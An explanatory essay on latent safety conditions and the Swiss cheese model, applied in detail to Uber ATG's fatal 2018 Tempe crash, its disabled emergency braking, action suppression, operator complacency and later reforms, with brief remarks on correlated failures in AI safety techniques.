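# Latent safety failures in autonomous vehicle companies, and what they imply for machine learning systems

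## What latent conditions are and where they arise in a driving programme

Latent safety failures are weaknesses that an organisation creates through earlier decisions and that do no harm until something else goes wrong. For example, a company might stop checking whether its test drivers watch the road and see no ill effect for a year. Safety researchers developed the idea in the 1980s, largely by studying disasters in nuclear power, chemicals, shipping and spaceflight. Investigators and academics now apply it to automated vehicles, which Uber, Cruise, Waymo, Tesla and other companies have put on public roads. These vehicles rely on machine learning, in which software learns much of its behaviour from training data rather than from hand-written rules. Their accident record therefore interests people who build other machine learning systems, including the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots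 and software agents.

### Active failures and latent conditions

The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished two ways people contribute to accidents. An active failure is an error or rule violation with an immediate bad effect, usually committed by someone at the controls, such as a pilot, train driver or control-room operator. A latent failure is a decision or action whose damage may stay hidden for a long time, until it combines with a local trigger such as an active failure, a technical fault or an unusual state of the system. Its defining feature is that it existed well before anyone could have recognised an accident in the making. Designers, senior executives, regulators, managers and maintenance staff are most likely to create latent failures, because they work at a distance from the machine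 and from the moment of the accident.

One of Reason's examples was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crew's oversight was an active failure, but the crew was also overworked and short-handed, and management was pressing hard for the ship to keep its schedule at Dover. Reason also cited an industry body's analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants, which counted 387 root causes. By his reckoning, operators had initiated only about 8% of them, and most of the others came from maintenance work or managers' decisions. The count depends on how analysts divide up causes, and it does not measure how many plants had the same weaknesses but no event.

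Reason later replaced "latent failure" with "latent condition". *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the change to advice from the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, who pointed out that a decision can leave a weakness behind without being an error. The distinction matters in a young industry, where engineers often make defensible choices whose drawbacks appear only after the vehicle, the streets or the staffing have changed.

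The best-known version of the theory is the Swiss cheese model, which Reason (2000) presented to medical readers in *Human error*. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that keep opening, closing and moving. If a hazard passes through one hole, the next slice normally stops it, so harm follows only when holes in many slices briefly line up. Latent conditions can make errors more likely in the workplace, through time pressure, fatigue or too few staff. They can also leave long-lasting holes in the safeguards, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. Most of the theory's practical value depends on Reason's claim that people can find and repair latent conditions before an accident, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee.

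### From data collection to deployment

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. The standards body SAE International grades vehicles from level 0 to level 5. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Safety Failures in Autonomous Driving* (Rahardjo, Winnyarto and colleagues, 2026), a human performs some or all of the driving task up to level 2, and the system performs all of it from level 3 upwards. Tesla's Autopilot is a driver assistance system, so the person behind the wheel remains the driver.

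A programme usually begins with data. Managers choose a city, cars with sensors record its streets, and engineers decide which recordings to label and which categories to use. If the recordings show few pedestrians in the road at night, the trained software may handle such pedestrians badly, and a test drawn from the same recordings will not reveal the problem.

Engineers then divide the driving software into functions. Perception software detects and classifies objects, prediction software estimates where they will go, planning software computes a path and a speed, and control software operates the steering and brakes. Each function has settings that somebody has to choose. A car that brakes at every uncertain detection gives its passengers a rough ride and may surprise the driver behind, but a car that waits for more certainty brakes later when the object is real.

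Before a new software version goes on the road, engineers can test it in simulation and on a closed track. They write the scenarios, and managers decide what result is good enough. On public roads, a test operator sits in the car to watch the system and take over when it errs. Managers decide how many operators ride in each car, how long a shift lasts and whether anyone reviews the in-car video. Operators see the vehicle's mistakes, but they usually have no say in whether reporting them leads to changes.

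Once the company removes the operator from the vehicle, remote assistance staff respond to the vehicle's requests for help or send it guidance, but do not drive it continuously. Engineers decide when the vehicle should request help and what the remote worker sees on the screen. Managers decide how many vehicles each worker serves. Regulators decide whether the company needs a permit, which crashes it must report and what would lead them to suspend it. Each software update repeats some of the earlier steps, and a company may extend the ODD to new streets or bad weather without revisiting decisions it made for the old one.

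Safety culture, the shared values and habits that decide how an organisation treats risk in practice, affects all of these choices. Reason linked it to reporting, because people report mistakes and near misses only if they trust the organisation, and that trust depends on a common understanding of which acts deserve blame. A test operator who expects to lose her job for admitting drowsiness will keep quiet, and her managers will go on believing that the shifts are short enough. Managers are also drawn towards production. In his 1990 paper, Reason observed that they get fast, clear feedback about it and only sparse, often misleading feedback about safety. A driving programme can count its miles every evening, but it has no daily count of safeguards that have stopped working.

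### The arithmetic of layered safeguards

Companies stack safeguards because the combined failure rate can be very low. Suppose that three layers stand between a software error and a collision, and that each fails 1 time in 10 when the car needs it. If the failures are independent, so that the failure of one layer makes the failure of another no more likely, all three fail together with probability

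0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 time in 1,000.

Now suppose that a single cause disables all three layers 2% of the time, and that in the remaining 98% they fail independently as before. The joint rate becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%.

That is about 21 times worse. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Someone who tested each layer separately would hardly notice it, since each would fail 11.8% of the time instead of 10%.

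In the same calculation, making the shared cause rarer lowers the joint failure rate far more than improving the individual layers. If engineers halve the ordinary failure rate of every layer, to 1 in 20, the joint rate falls only from 2.10% to 2.01%. Halving the frequency of the shared cause lowers it to about 1.1%. Adding a fourth layer that also fails 1 time in 10 cuts the joint rate to about 0.2% if the shared cause cannot affect that layer, and otherwise leaves it at about 2.0%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the shared cause occurs much more often than separate failures of every layer at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) work out the extreme case for techniques meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Ten independent techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail together once in ten billion. If their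 failures coincide perfectly, the rate is 1 in 10, the same as for a single technique.

In a driving programme, a common cause can affect several safety layers. Darkness can degrade both a camera image and an operator's view of the road. A launch deadline can shorten track tests, reduce staffing and lead a manager to put off repairing an alarm. Reason argued that people higher in an organisation have more opportunity to create latent conditions, and their decisions are a particular concern because a single one can weaken several layers at once. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities for separate components, ignore the tiny product, and gain a false sense of control.

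### Macrae's five domains of risk

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) analysed 48 public reports on Uber's self-driving programme, one of whose test vehicles killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. He coded the contributing factors the reports described and grouped them into five domains of sociotechnical risk, meaning risk that arises from people, organisations and technology together. These domains suggest where to look for shared causes.

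- Structural risk comes from the way parts of the system depend on one another. Uber's programme depended on a person's unbroken attention to catch the software's failures.
- Organisational risk comes from supervision, staffing and oversight. Uber had no safety management system, that is, no standing procedures for finding and controlling operational risks.
- Technological risk comes from what the machine can and cannot do. When Uber's software changed its classification of an object, it could no longer use the object's earlier movements to predict a path.
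- Epistemic risk comes from gaps in what people know about the system. Several serious near misses at Uber reportedly waited days for a review.
- Cultural risk comes from shared values and beliefs. Uber staff who thought the vehicles unsafe reportedly had no authority to halt testing.

The domains overlap, as Macrae points out, so a list of separate weaknesses would miss the connections between them. For example, Uber's eagerness to accumulate autonomous miles was part of its culture, and it was reportedly one reason for an organisational change, the cut from two operators in each car to one.

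The evidence is stronger for some of the five domains than for others. Macrae's structural and technological examples rest mostly on the federal crash investigation, while many of the cultural and epistemic ones come from press reports that relied on company insiders. He calls the framework provisional because it comes from a single case. He chose that case because investigators and reporters had documented it in unusual detail, but one crash cannot show how common the same patterns are in other programmes. The crash also predates large fleets without operators and did not involve remote assistance staff. The five domains are best used as a list of places to look for latent conditions.

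### Accidents as failures of control

Some safety researchers regard slices and holes as the wrong starting point. Jens Rasmussen, a pioneer of cognitive engineering whose work influenced Reason's, saw errors as a by-product of the way people adapt to complex work. Larouzee and Le Coze explain that, on this view, trying to eliminate errors type by type is unrealistic, because people recover from most of them. Rasmussen also described how everyday practice across an organisation drifts towards the boundary of safe operation under pressure to save money and effort. People may not know where that boundary is until they have crossed it.

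Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the fullest alternative. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out her theory and applies it to AI. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Designers first identify hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. They then turn each hazard into a constraint on design or operation, such as a minimum distance between the car and any pedestrian. Software, a person, a company rule or a law must enforce the constraint. She attributes accidents to inadequate control, which can occur even when every component works as specified.

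On this account, a controller, whether human or machine, needs four things: a goal that includes the safety constraint, a means of acting on the system, feedback about the system's state, and a reasonably accurate model of how the system behaves. For example, a test operator may have the goal and the brake pedal but receive no signal when the software loses track of an object ahead. Her model of the car is then wrong, so she brakes too late even though no part has broken. Leveson lists the possible control errors as an unsafe action, a missing action, an action at the wrong time, and an action that stops too soon or goes on too long. Analysts use her hazard analysis method, STPA, to look for such errors before an accident happens.

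Reason would count the same missing signal as a latent condition, a hole that a designer left. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, finds Reason's and Leveson's approaches very similar, and he rejects Leveson's charge that Reason merely reinvented the domino model of the 1930s. (*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also classes Reason's model and the domino model together, as chain-of-event models.) Hopkins is right that their logic differs, because one falling domino is enough to topple the next, whereas in Reason's model each failure is necessary for the accident but none is sufficient, since the next barrier should normally hold. In practice, Reason's and Leveson's approaches differ in where an analyst begins. Someone who begins with Reason's slices examines the safeguards a company has, while someone who begins with Leveson's constraints asks who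 enforces each one and may find that nobody does.

### Chance and hindsight

Kroll and colleagues make a different complaint, that the Swiss cheese model assumes failures are random. Some readers have taken it that way. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes holes that open and close at random and a hazard that gets through when they happen to align. But in the 2000 article that popularised the image, Reason wrote that mishaps are "far from being random", that they fall into recurrent patterns, and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. His 1997 version of the model traced the holes to conditions in the workplace and the organisation. The simpler 2000 drawing, which most people remember, left out those causal paths.

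Perneger questioned 85 professionals, mostly from health care quality and policy, who said they knew the Swiss cheese model well. Only about a third agreed that a hole could represent a latent error, and three in ten counted an active error among the holes. The respondents were volunteers and the questionnaire had not been validated, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but many users seem to know the picture but not the theory behind it. Hopkins grants that barriers often depend on one another and says this is not the model's fault, which is fair to Reason. Anyone who works from the drawing still has to add the common causes, and without them the calculation above is wrong by a factor of 21.

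The harder problem is hindsight, because an investigator who looks far enough back from a crash will always find some earlier decision that contributed. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, objected that the Swiss cheese model had led transport investigators into a "tenacious and dogmatic search for latent conditions". Reason had seen this danger in 1990, when he compared latent failures to germs that live in the body without causing illness. He conceded that the comparison would be worthless if people could identify such failures only in retrospect. He asked for general indicators of an organisation's health, and for proof that they correlate with accident rates across many kinds of system.

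Hopkins answers that investigators look for "but-for" causes, those without which the accident would not have happened. Every accident has countless such causes. An injured worker would not have been hurt if they had stayed at home that day, but knowing this doesn't help anyone. Hopkins therefore argues that investigators should keep to causes that somebody could have controlled. He accepts that hindsight distorts judgement when the aim is to assign blame, but considers it an advantage when the aim is prevention, because investigators can see what the people involved could not.

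This is a good rule for choosing among causes after the event, but it does not establish that anyone could have picked out the dangerous condition beforehand from all the others that never hurt anybody. Comparisons between organisations can help show which conditions are dangerous. Reason cited research on matched companies in which the quality of the safety information system was second only to top management's concern with safety in distinguishing safe companies from unsafe ones. For a single crash, the best evidence that the company could have known about the weakness is usually a document written well before it, such as an operator's complaint, a record of a failed test or a manager's warning. Without such a document, the investigator still has to show what a competent inspector would have found the day before the crash.

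## Risk assessment and disabled safeguards at Uber

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The car was under the control of an experimental automated driving system fitted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), and a test operator sat in the driver's seat. Investigators obtained both the vehicle's data and the company's policies, which makes the crash a good case for asking what a competent inspector would have found the day before.

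The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Companies take part in NTSB investigations, and the group that gathered the technical facts for this one included an Uber manager and a Volvo director, according to the NTSB's supporting *Vehicle Automation Report*. ATG also supplied most of the data for the sequence of events below, although investigators checked the car's speed and movements against Volvo's separate recorders.

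### From detection to impact

ATG's system detected objects with a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and with eight radars and eleven cameras. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of its class and from its tracking history, meaning its previously detected positions. For example, the software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

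Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. A newly labelled bicycle therefore had no record of movement, even if the sensors had followed the same object for several seconds. The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it assumed the object would stay where it was and counted it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from a pedestrian's measured speed that she would cross, as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

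It never classified Herzberg as one. The table condenses the NTSB's log of the last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
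| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency detected |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel |

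During these seconds Herzberg walked from the turning lanes beside the median, across the left through lane and into the car's lane. The sensors tracked her throughout, but each time the software changed her classification, it lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to build a new history, it combined that history with the wrong goal and predicted a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the left lane, parallel to the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer to her right. By 1.2 seconds she had moved further across, and the plan no longer worked. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because its route included a right turn ahead.

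The system reported no sensor or system fault during the trip. When nothing has broken but the design cannot handle a situation, engineers call the hazard a functional insufficiency. Fault monitoring does not reveal this kind of weakness, so somebody has to look for it in the design.

### The suppressed second

ATG's engineers had also written special rules for hard braking. They defined an emergency as any situation where the car could avoid a collision only by decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or with a jerk (rate of change of deceleration) above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). The car could brake harder than that, at an average of 0.92 times gravity on that stretch of road, according to a Tempe police calculation.

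When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, a delay ATG called "action suppression." During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take control. ATG told investigators it was worried that false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* reports that the car alerted the operator when the second began. According to the NTSB's final report, the car gave no alert then, and the first sound came 0.2 seconds before impact.

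If the danger remained after the second had passed, the software applied its maximum permitted braking only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Together, these rules made hard braking unlikely in a real emergency. The software entered suppression only when the permitted braking could not prevent a collision. A second later the car was closer to the obstacle, so the permitted braking would be enough only if the obstacle had moved away or the situation had otherwise eased. Concern about false alarms is a good reason to wait, since a spurious obstacle may vanish, but a much weaker reason to brake gently once the software has spent a second checking and the obstacle is still there. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could make technical sense in a system under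 development, but found that withholding braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second suppression of braking would have achieved little while the jerk limit stayed in place. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had begun to brake immediately, within its permitted limits, it would have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The reduction is small because, under the jerk limit, the car needed more than a second to reach its full permitted braking. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that ATG adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been 22 or 23 mph. These figures ignore any delay in the brakes and the extra distance Herzberg would have walked.

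### Volvo's deactivated emergency braking

The car had left the factory with a separate safeguard, Volvo's City Safety system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists ahead, warn the driver, and brake automatically if the driver did nothing. With Volvo's cooperation, ATG designed its test vehicles to switch these functions off whenever ATG's system took control and back on when a person drove.

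According to METRO Magazine, Uber said early on that emergency braking was off under computer control to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. Uber and Volvo later gave the NTSB more specific reasons for switching off Volvo's system. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, so they were highly likely to misinterpret signals. Volvo had also not designed the brake module to prioritise one command if both systems sent a command to brake.

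These were real engineering problems, and ATG broke no federal standard, because none required automatic emergency braking. But ATG did not fully replace the braking function it removed. Unlike Volvo's system, ATG's would not brake to soften an impact, so in this respect the experimental car protected pedestrians less well than the Volvo sold to customers.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle, based on video from the crash, to estimate what the missing system would have done. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the car avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car struck her at less than 10 mph.

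Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its model assumed perfectly working sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The result also looks a little better than the system's specification, which covered pedestrians at car speeds of up to 43 mph and speed reductions of up to 28 mph. At 1.4 seconds the car was travelling at 43 to 44 mph, so a 28 mph reduction would have left an impact at about 15 mph. However, when Thatcham Research, an independent British vehicle-testing organisation, sent a standard XC90 at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system would probably have prevented Herzberg's death or at least given her a much better chance of surviving, but 17 in 20 should not be read as the probability that she would have escaped.

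### Safety responsibilities at ATG

ATG employed more than 1,000 people at five locations. Its Tempe centre had 40 test vehicles, 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Yet ATG had no corporate safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also held those duties. ATG also had no formal safety plan, the document in which a company normally sets out who must assess which risks.

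Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had a list of core values and a set of rules for operators, covering phones, seat belts, driving hours and drug tests. Supervisors applied some of the rules only sporadically. The operator in the Tempe crash never took a drug test, although the policy required one before employment, during employment and after a crash. Investigators found no sign that drugs had impaired her, but they cited the missing tests as evidence that ATG did not take its own rules seriously.

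Making the head of operations responsible for safety gave one person the potentially conflicting jobs of keeping the cars running and judging when running them was too dangerous. ATG's records illustrate the misleading safety feedback that Reason described. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, ATG logged 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In the only two where the test car struck something, it hit a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. A manager who looked only at these numbers could easily have concluded that pedestrians were not a serious problem.

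Employees knew about the hazard, however. ATG's trainers used motorised dummies on a closed course to teach operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them on the road. The training and these encounters predate the crash, so this evidence does not depend on hindsight. Although one group of employees taught operators to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks, another group was running software that did not assign those pedestrians a goal of crossing.

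### Questions for a risk review

Anyone who compared the training course with the software's list of goals would have had reason to ask what the car did when a pedestrian crossed in the middle of a block. Engineers could have found out with a simulation or a track test. Either might also have exposed the loss of tracking history, but only if the test pedestrian was hard to classify. To be sure of finding that fault, a reviewer would have had to ask how the car behaved while the software was unsure what an object was. Engineers could have tested this without putting anyone at risk by feeding the software a recorded object whose label kept changing.

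A reviewer of action suppression would need to ask who protected the pedestrian during the one second in which the car did nothing. ATG relied on the operator but gave her no signal that the delay had started. The delay was no use to an operator who had already seen the danger, and it did not alert one who had missed it. To assess the rule against braking to soften an impact, the reviewer would need to compare impact speeds with and without the rule, which takes a few lines of arithmetic.

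When a company removes a safety function, someone should list everything that function did and say what will now do it. If a reviewer had had such a list when ATG switched off Volvo's braking, they would have noticed that nothing in the car would brake hard for an unavoidable collision. The reviewer could also have asked what it would take to keep both Volvo's system and ATG's running. ATG found this out after the crash, when it changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which system would take priority.

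Each of these choices might still have passed if considered alone. An engineer could defend the software's trouble with jaywalkers, the suppressed second, or Volvo's missing system by pointing out that the operator would brake. In autumn 2017 ATG also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked its in-car video to see whether the remaining operator was watching the road. Because every defense relied on the same person, her inattention was a common cause that removed the backup for all the other weaknesses at once. Someone had to consider the decisions together to see this, and ATG had given nobody that job full time.

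It is uncertain whether a review would have caught the problems. Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, re-examined the crash for latent failures, but cautioned that such studies can draw only on what investigators were able to obtain, and warned of hindsight bias. The warning about hindsight bias applies most strongly to the tracking history, an interaction between two pieces of software that a reviewer could easily have missed. It applies less to action suppression and Volvo's braking, because engineers made those choices deliberately and could have stated their effects in advance. Even a thorough review guarantees little if its author cannot stop the tests, and a safety manager under pressure to accumulate miles might have approved them despite knowing about the problems.

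### The dispute over probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also found that ATG contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too few measures against automation complacency. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it usually works. The NTSB attributed all three failures to ATG's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

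Straightforward evidence supports the finding. Company rules banned phone use, and the operator's account was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but calls its conclusion, that the operator's inattention was the probable cause, astonishing. The NTSB had itself explained that people are very poor at watching a reliable machine for rare failures, so Green argues that her inattention was a predictable result of the work ATG had given her. He would instead ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death, and ATG had far more of both than an operator with a few seconds to act. He suspects that the NTSB follows an old convention in transport safety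 of naming the last event before the accident as the "probable cause". Since the operator is usually the last person able to change the outcome, this convention tends to assign the cause to operators regardless of who created the danger.

Parts of Green's argument are weaker. He faults the system for not requesting a takeover early enough, as a car at SAE level 3 should, but ATG's procedures required the operator to watch the road continuously and did not promise her a warning. He also thinks Herzberg's behaviour was probably the major cause, but pedestrians do cross city streets away from crosswalks, and a company that tests there has to plan for it, as ATG's own trainers did. It is also not obvious that the operator's behaviour was, as he puts it, inevitable. Her programme began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so on this trip at least, her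 distraction did not follow a long spell of monotony.

The operator's earlier trips may explain why the risk seemed small to her. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted in a concurring statement that she had completed the same route 73 times. He blamed automation complacency, which he said also affected the managers who had removed the second operator because everything was going well.

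Much of the disagreement is about how the NTSB's finding is labelled. US regulations define the NTSB's investigations as fact-finding and exclude questions of fault or liability. All six of its recommendations went to organisations, including one to ATG. CollisionWeek quoted the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that "safety starts at the top". He went on to describe the collision as the last link in a long chain. The same article called the official finding the "immediate cause", which is probably closer to what the NTSB meant.

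In Reason's terms, the operator committed the active failure and ATG had created the latent conditions. Both pass Hopkins's "but-for" test, since Herzberg would probably have survived if the operator had been watching or if Volvo's braking had been on. The test gives no reason to rank one above the other, but the company's part matters more for prevention. If ATG had replaced this operator with a more careful one the day before, the car would still have had every weakness described above, and the next lapse in attention would have carried the same risk. The NTSB's wording is therefore defensible as a description of the final seconds, but a reader who stops at the probable cause will miss the causes that ATG could most easily have removed.

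### What Uber changed

The day after the crash, ATG stopped testing on public roads at all its sites. A week later, Arizona's governor ordered its permission to test in the state suspended. In FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*, a spokesperson said the company regretted the crash. After an internal and an external review, ATG resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph, down from 45 mph in Tempe.

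By then ATG had addressed each of the design problems. Volvo's warning and braking functions stayed on while ATG's system drove. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block. ATG had phased out action suppression, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

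ATG then simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time to avoid her. This is encouraging, but ATG's engineers knew which crash they had to prevent, so the result does not show how the software would handle an unfamiliar one. ATG also reported that removing the one-second delay before braking had not increased false alarms, but it had established this only at speeds of up to 25 mph. Whether false alarms would again be a problem at 45 mph remained unknown.

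ATG also created a safety department independent of development and testing, put an experienced safety manager in charge, and moved operational safety and operator training into it from the operations department. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. ATG went back to putting two operators in each car and monitored their attention in real time. It also began to build a safety management system, which it expected to take four or five years. The NTSB said only that these steps began to address the deficiencies, which was fair because much of the evidence consisted of plans.

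In August 2020, Uber updated its voluntary safety assessment and promised to make more safety information public (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). ATG had told investigators that its safety management system would be fully in place by 2024, but another developer acquired ATG before then. On 26 April 2024, the NTSB closed its recommendation to complete the system, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

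## Test operators and drivers as the last safeguard

ATG's engineers could accept hesitant software because a test operator sat behind the wheel. Tesla similarly relies on customers who drive with Autopilot. Both arrangements require a person to watch a machine that usually works, notice the rare failure, and act within a few seconds.

### Why attention declines

Automation complacency develops partly through ordinary learning. An operator who checks the road and finds the car driving normally learns that the check was unnecessary. If she looks away for four seconds and nothing happens, she learns that looking away was safe, and both lessons are nearly always correct. The NTSB cited evidence of complacency from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship, and noted that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when those failures are rare.

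Suppose the software in Tempe made a dangerous error once in every 500 runs. An operator who had run the route 73 times, like the one in the crash, would have an 86% chance of never having seen such an error, whereas ATG's fleet would have had about 100 of them in its 50,000 runs. If engineers then cut the error rate to a tenth, almost 99% of operators with 73 runs would never have seen one.

Better software can still reduce the total risk. If dangerous errors become ten times rarer while the operator's chance of missing one rises from 20% to 60%, missed errors fall by 70%. However, the operator now catches only 40% of errors instead of 80%, and a company that still assumes 80% will overestimate how safe its cars are.

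Experiencing a failure has the opposite effect, though it may not last. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, drivers who encountered the system's limits trusted it less and took fewer long glances away from the road than drivers in a companion study who did not encounter them, although both groups spent a similar share of time looking away. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, simulated a level 3 car, which lets drivers do other things until it signals them to take over. Drivers monitored it more when a failure began and less as soon as it ended, and their trust recovered fully.

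Waiting also slows people down. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked 12 volunteers to supervise a simulated aircraft autopilot for about 90 minutes while its altitude, speed, heading and flap position drifted slightly on a screen. Every 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot made a larger change, and the volunteer had to judge whether it followed a simple rule. Volunteers reacted more slowly after longer gaps. The sample was small and young, and test operators may wait hours for an event that matters, so the experiment is better evidence that waiting slows reactions than of how much it slows them on the road.

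A larger experiment found that supervisors can be slow even when they are looking in the right place. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, put 48 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each completed four drives of about nine minutes through a town at 30 mph, two by day and two after dark. In each pair, they controlled the car in one drive and supervised it with their hands off the wheel in the other. The researchers told participants to watch the road and take over because the automation could not respond to hazards. In every drive, two pedestrians and an oncoming car moved into the participant's path, and three similar road users approached but stopped.

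Eye-tracking showed no significant difference in how early people first looked at the road users who entered their path. The difference came in what they did next:

| Hazard | Extra delay before braking or steering when supervising |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.97 seconds |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.64 seconds |
| Oncoming car | 1.05 seconds |

People who were driving often slowed before the hazard had fully developed, while supervisors tended to wait until it had. At 30 mph, the extra delay adds 28 to 46 feet of travel. These participants encountered an event about once a minute and knew the system could not detect hazards, so they had little opportunity to become complacent. Complacency would probably lengthen the delay. Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier 40-minute experiment by Greenlee and others, in which people's ability to tell hazards from harmless events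 declined more under level 2 automation than in manual driving.

Some researchers doubt how well laboratory results apply outside the laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports Hancock's objection that experimenters create the decline in attention by imposing an artificial vigil. In response, the review cites studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring that found similar failures in realistic settings. This answers the objection only in part, because many driving studies use simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Records from test programmes are useful because they describe people at work on real roads.

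### How Uber managed its operators

ATG originally put two people in each car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other, called an event tagger, sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's planned path and recorded anything unusual. In September and October 2017, after installing a tablet that made recording simpler, ATG gave both jobs to one operator. It told investigators that this allowed it to run more test vehicles. The operator in the Tempe crash had started training as an event tagger and switched to training as a sole operator on 25 October.

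An operator working alone had to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake while she watched both the road and the system. She also had to record events on the tablet, which usually took only one or two touches but required her to look away from the road.

Each car had a camera facing the operator. ATG said managers checked the videos at random, but it could not document how often. It recorded a check only when managers found a violation, and it acknowledged that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report about a particular operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. ATG retrained nine and dismissed nine, although its disciplinary policy classed phone use at the wheel as a critical violation that led to dismissal.

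Nobody can calculate a rate of phone use from the 18 cases, because ATG did not record the checks that found nothing. Phone use was nearly universal among those checked if managers had looked at 20 operators, but rare if they had looked at 2,000 videos. The cases do show that ATG knew before the crash that some operators used phones while supervising its cars.

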